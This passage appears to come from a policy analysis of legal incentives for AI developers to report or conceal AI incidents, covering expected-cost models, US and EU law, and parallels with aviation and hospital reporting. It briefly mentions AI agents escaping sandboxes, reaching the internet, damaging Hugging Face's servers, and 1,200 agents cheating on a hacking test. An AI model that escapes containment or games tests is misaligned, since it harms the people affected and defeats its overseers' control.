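If X is zero, concealment has an expected cost of $12.3 million, which is $27.7 million less than reporting. Concealment remains cheaper until 0.3 × (41 + X) reaches 40, when X is about $92 million. The fine adds only $300,000 to the expected cost of concealment.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Cost of concealment if X is zero | X at which the two cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|
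| Starting case | $40 million | $12.3 million | $92.3 million |
| Fine of $3 million, New York's maximum for a later violation | $40 million | $12.9 million | $90.3 million |
| Fine of $50 million | $40 million | $27 million | $43.3 million |
| Probability of discovery of 0.7 | $40 million | $28.7 million | $16.1 million |
| Legal protection cuts the extra damages from reporting to $10 million | $10 million | $12.3 million | Reporting is already cheaper |

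A $50 million fine and a 0.7 probability of discovery would raise the expected cost of concealment to $63 million, so the developer would report even if X were zero. The largest EU fines could be enough by themselves. If the earlier hypothetical company with a turnover of 20 billion expected the Commission to impose a fine of 600 million, its expected cost of concealment would rise to 192 million.

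A cover-up could plausibly cost a large company $92 million. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and stay quiet, and told the public only a year later, under a new chief executive. It then paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Some of that was for the breach itself, so how much the concealment cost is uncertain. At Cruise, concealment would have cost more than $92 million if it caused even a fifth of the $500 million in restructuring costs.

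People who decide to conceal an incident can also be punished personally. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation and hiding a felony, and a judge later sentenced him to probation. A manager might therefore refuse to hide an incident even when hiding it would save the company money. Many companies would also report simply because the law requires it.

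The chance that an unreported incident is discovered depends partly on outsiders. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes systems that take reports from users and victims as well as companies, which would make silence riskier. House Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies from January 2027, which could uncover incidents that the companies never disclosed. A developer can reduce the chance of discovery by deleting its logs, but it then risks a court penalty.

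#### The thin report

A developer can also file a report that satisfies the law but contains little detail. California and New York require only four items, including a short statement of what happened. If such a report added $5 million to expected damages, it would cost the developer less than either a detailed report or concealment. The state would learn that an incident had occurred, but other developers would learn almost nothing about how to prevent the next one. Any protection therefore has to encourage developers to include detail as well as to file.

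Near misses create a slightly different problem. Nobody has a loss to sue over, but the report can become evidence in a later case. Suppose a developer reports in March that an agent nearly escaped through a particular flaw, and in June another agent escapes through the same flaw and does damage. The March report is strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger and had three months to fix it. A court would be right to take that seriously, but the developer's lawyers might still have preferred that the report not be made.

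### What current law protects

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain the state's copy on request. But the exemption probably doesn't stop an injured person from obtaining the report in a lawsuit. The Public Records Act doesn't affect litigants' rights to demand evidence from each other, and in California only a statute can create a new privilege (a right to withhold evidence). SB 53 doesn't create one for incident reports.

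If the patient in the earlier dosing example had been in Fresno instead of Albany, the patient's lawyer could ask the developer for its copy of the report. The hearsay rule would not ordinarily exclude the report, because a claimant may use an opposing party's own statements against it. California's Office of Emergency Services might resist handing over its copy by claiming the state's privilege for information that officials receive in confidence. A court would usually weigh that claim against the claimant's need for the evidence. The developer could not rely on the privilege, because it belongs to the agency.

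Before passing a report on, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the list does not include the developer's legal exposure.

New York's RAISE Act leads to much the same result. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a report stays exempt from public-records requests even after the state office sends it to another agency, but the section does not address use in court. Because the New York Legislature also preserved existing rights and remedies, it would be even harder to argue that the Act implies a privilege. A developer that blamed someone else for the harm might have to make that argument to a jury that had seen its report.

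One rule of evidence does help developers that fix problems they find. In federal and California courts, a claimant generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. A developer can therefore close the internet connection without conceding that it should already have been closed. But courts have often declined to extend this protection to a report explaining why the repair was necessary.

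#### The EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU's Code recognise in its recitals that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should stop a regulator from treating the filing itself as an admission. But recitals in a voluntary code don't bind a national court hearing a claim for compensation, and the court could still read the facts in the report.

The final report must include a root-cause analysis, which could damage the developer's case in court. The incident-reporting measures in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) do not bar the use of that analysis in litigation. The AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential information they receive, but a claimant may be able to get the same document from the developer through a court order.

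#### Lawyers and internal investigations

Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice from a lawyer. In *Upjohn* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege covers what employees tell their company's lawyers but not the underlying facts. If an engineer emails the company's lawyer about an open internet connection, the email can stay private, but the engineer must answer truthfully if asked under oath whether the connection was open.

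A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Companies therefore often have a law firm hire the technical investigators after a data breach, but this doesn't always protect the investigators' report. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on its breach, even though a law firm had commissioned it, because the bank already had a contract with the same investigators and would have needed a similar report for business reasons.

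The retailer Target had more success in 2015, when a court let it withhold most of its lawyers' material. Target had run two investigations of its data breach, one to inform its lawyers and the other as an ordinary business matter. An AI developer could copy this arrangement, but its most candid analysis might then stay with the lawyers while the engineers who have to fix the sandbox receive a blander version.

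Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found something similar in cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), which draws on more than 60 interviews, describes lawyers who told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports or not to write a report at all. The next team to examine the system then has less information.

Giving a privileged analysis to the government can also end the privilege. In 2012 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that a company could not voluntarily share documents with prosecutors and still withhold them from private claimants. California's state courts make an exception for coerced disclosure, which might protect the disclosures SB 53 requires. But the statute requires only a short statement, so the exception would probably not cover a full root-cause analysis that a developer volunteered.

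### How aviation separates learning from blame

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports in 1976. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes identifying information before anyone else sees a report and returns proof of filing to the sender, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*.

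A pilot who can prove they filed a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an accidental violation, though the FAA may still record the violation. The FAA does not use the reports themselves in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The scheme gives no immunity from claims for damages.

NASA has received more than two million reports and says that it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that pilots trust the scheme, but much weaker evidence that it prevents crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. No one can calculate how often an error happens from these reports either, because people choose whether to send them.

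Removing names would also work less well for AI developers. Thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake, but an account of 1,200 agents trying to cheat on a hacking test points to very few companies. Because of the exception for accidents, a close copy of the scheme would protect a developer that reported an agent reaching the internet and stopping there, but not one whose agent went on to damage Hugging Face's servers.

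#### Keeping the accident board out of the courtroom

Federal law bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from that accident. The Board can therefore state what it thinks caused a crash without deciding who pays, and airlines and manufacturers that assist its investigators have less to fear from its conclusions.

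Victims' families keep access to most of the facts because the Board lets courts use its investigators' factual reports. These reports contain measurements and other evidence but not the Board's judgment on the probable cause, so the families must pay their own experts to explain what the evidence means. The rule does not cover documents the airline wrote.

AI has no comparable body. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face intrusion under an agreement with OpenAI that set the limits on their work. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. If Congress applied a similar rule to such an agency, developers would have less reason to resist its questions, but the agency would still need the power to demand logs.

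### What hospitals have learned

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals send reports of errors to specialist organisations without creating evidence for a malpractice case. The reports are privileged in civil, criminal and administrative proceedings, with narrow exceptions. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, so a patient who received the wrong drug can still prove it from the chart.

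In 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals in Medicare worked with one of these organisations. Of those, 80% said the feedback had helped prevent later harm, though this is the hospitals' own opinion. The other 41% of hospitals did not take part even though the privilege was available. The lessons also spread slowly. The national database that combines the reports did not publish any data until 2019.

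The privilege is designed for voluntary reports. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that it did not cover incident reports that state law already required. A legislature that copied the hospital statute for AI would therefore have to explicitly extend the privilege to mandatory reports, or the developer's most important filing might be unprotected.

#### Michigan's disclosure programme

The University of Michigan's health system took almost the opposite approach. In 2001 it began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it concluded its care had been at fault, but it continued to defend care it considered reasonable. The programme was fully operating by 2003.

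Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared the system's claims before and after this change, using records from 1995 to 2007, in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* (2010):

| Measure | Before | After full implementation |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

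Total liability costs, adjusted for the number of patient encounters, fell by about 59%, even though lawyers often expect an admission to bring more claims and larger payments.

But the study had no comparison group. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The system also employed its own doctors and insured itself, which made it much easier to agree on an offer. In 2018 Kachalia and others compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had similar programmes with hospitals that had none. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other outcomes did not change significantly, and none of the four did worse.

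An AI developer could try this when the harm is limited and it knows the victim. In the Fresno example, it could tell the bookkeeping firm what happened and offer the $150,000 before either side had spent much on lawyers. It might hesitate to do the same after an incident affecting thousands of businesses, since the others would learn from the first offer whom to sue. Unlike a hospital, which has its patient's name and address, a developer may first have to work out from damaged logs which company its agent entered.

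### Options for AI developers

GovAI's September brief recommends piloting safe harbours for candid, early reporting. A legislature could let the pilot expire if the reports contained little useful information. But with perhaps a dozen large developers, it would be hard to tell whether the protection had affected their reporting.

| Option | What the reporting developer gains | What an injured person can still use | Main weakness |
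|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot safe harbour | Temporary protection on terms the legislature sets | Depends on the terms | Too few developers for a clear test |
| Protection of the report but not the facts | No use of the report in court | Logs, ordinary emails and testimony | Claimants must reconstruct what happened |
| Immunity from fines but not compensation | No penalty for violations the report reveals | Everything, including the report | Little benefit where damages far exceed fines |
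| Immunity from compensation | No damages | No claim for damages | Victims bear the loss, and developers have less reason to take care |

The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 already bars courts from admitting a company's required report of certain cyberattacks as evidence. It also bars claimants from obtaining documents that the company created solely to prepare the report. Claimants can still get the facts from logs and emails that existed for other reasons. Extending this rule to AI incidents would be fairly simple, at least for federal reports.

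How much the rule would encourage reporting depends on what the report adds to the other evidence. If claimants could prove the same case from the logs, the cost of reporting in the invented example would stay close to $40 million. The rule would help most with opinions written in hindsight. An engineer's comment that the team "should have seen this coming" may help colleagues decide which alerts to take more seriously, but without the rule, a claimant's lawyer would read it to the jury.

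Immunity only from fines would change very little under the state laws, because a developer spared a $1 million penalty would still face the $40 million in damages. It could matter much more in the EU, where a report that revealed a breach of the AI Act might lead to a fine of hundreds of millions of euros.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours that protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary version of the scheme, it also suggests something like a bond, which developers would pay before joining and get back gradually if they took part in good faith. In the invented example, forfeiting a bond of about $92 million on discovery would make up for an X of zero. The state would already hold the money, so it would not have to win a lawsuit to collect it.

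#### What Washington has offered

On 12 November the Super Intelligence Force discussed legal protection for companies that report incidents, but accounts differ on who would get it. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian newspaper's version of a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed official who said the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters story based on an official statement, describes options for critical-infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies.

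Even on the broader account, agencies can limit only their own enforcement, so they cannot stop the Fresno firm from suing in a California court. Twelve months of protection is also short for a developer whose victims may have two or three years to sue.

A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, and some developers may already rely on it. It covers the sharing more than the incident itself. The law was due to expire in December, according to CNA, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned in September that its expiry could materially change the risk of disclosing. Representative Moran's reporting bill would protect sensitive and classified information, but the announcement in the Gladewater Mirror mentions no protection from lawsuits. The Commerce Department could also share the reports with law enforcement.

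### The objection on behalf of victims

The developer's report may be the only account an injured person has of what the agent did. If the developer has deleted its logs, a rule that keeps the report out of court could defeat a valid claim. Such a rule could also weaken a developer's incentive to take precautions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore favours liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour.

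Supporters of protection can reply that victims gain nothing from a report the developer never writes. In the invented example, victims of a concealed incident would receive $12 million on average (0.3 × $40 million). If protection reduced what a reporting developer pays to the same $12 million, victims would be no worse off on average, and other developers would learn about the flaw. This reply holds only for developers that would otherwise have stayed silent. If a developer would have reported anyway, protection would leave its victims with $28 million less.

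A narrower rule would avoid much of that loss. It would apply only if the developer reported on time, preserved the logs and told the victims what had happened, and it would not cover deliberate wrongdoing. TinyFish describes a proposal called SAFE, backed by more than 120 organisations, that lists nine categories of evidence to preserve after an incident involving an AI agent, including prompts, tool calls and human approvals. With those records, a claimant could do without the developer's analysis, but would pay more in experts' fees.

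Telling the victims makes the protection less attractive to the developer, because much of the $40 million comes from victims learning whom to sue. If the narrower rule reduced the cost of reporting only to $30 million, concealment would still be cheaper unless the fine and the other losses together came to at least $60 million. A $60 million fine would be 0.3% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but it is 60 times California's current maximum for a violation.
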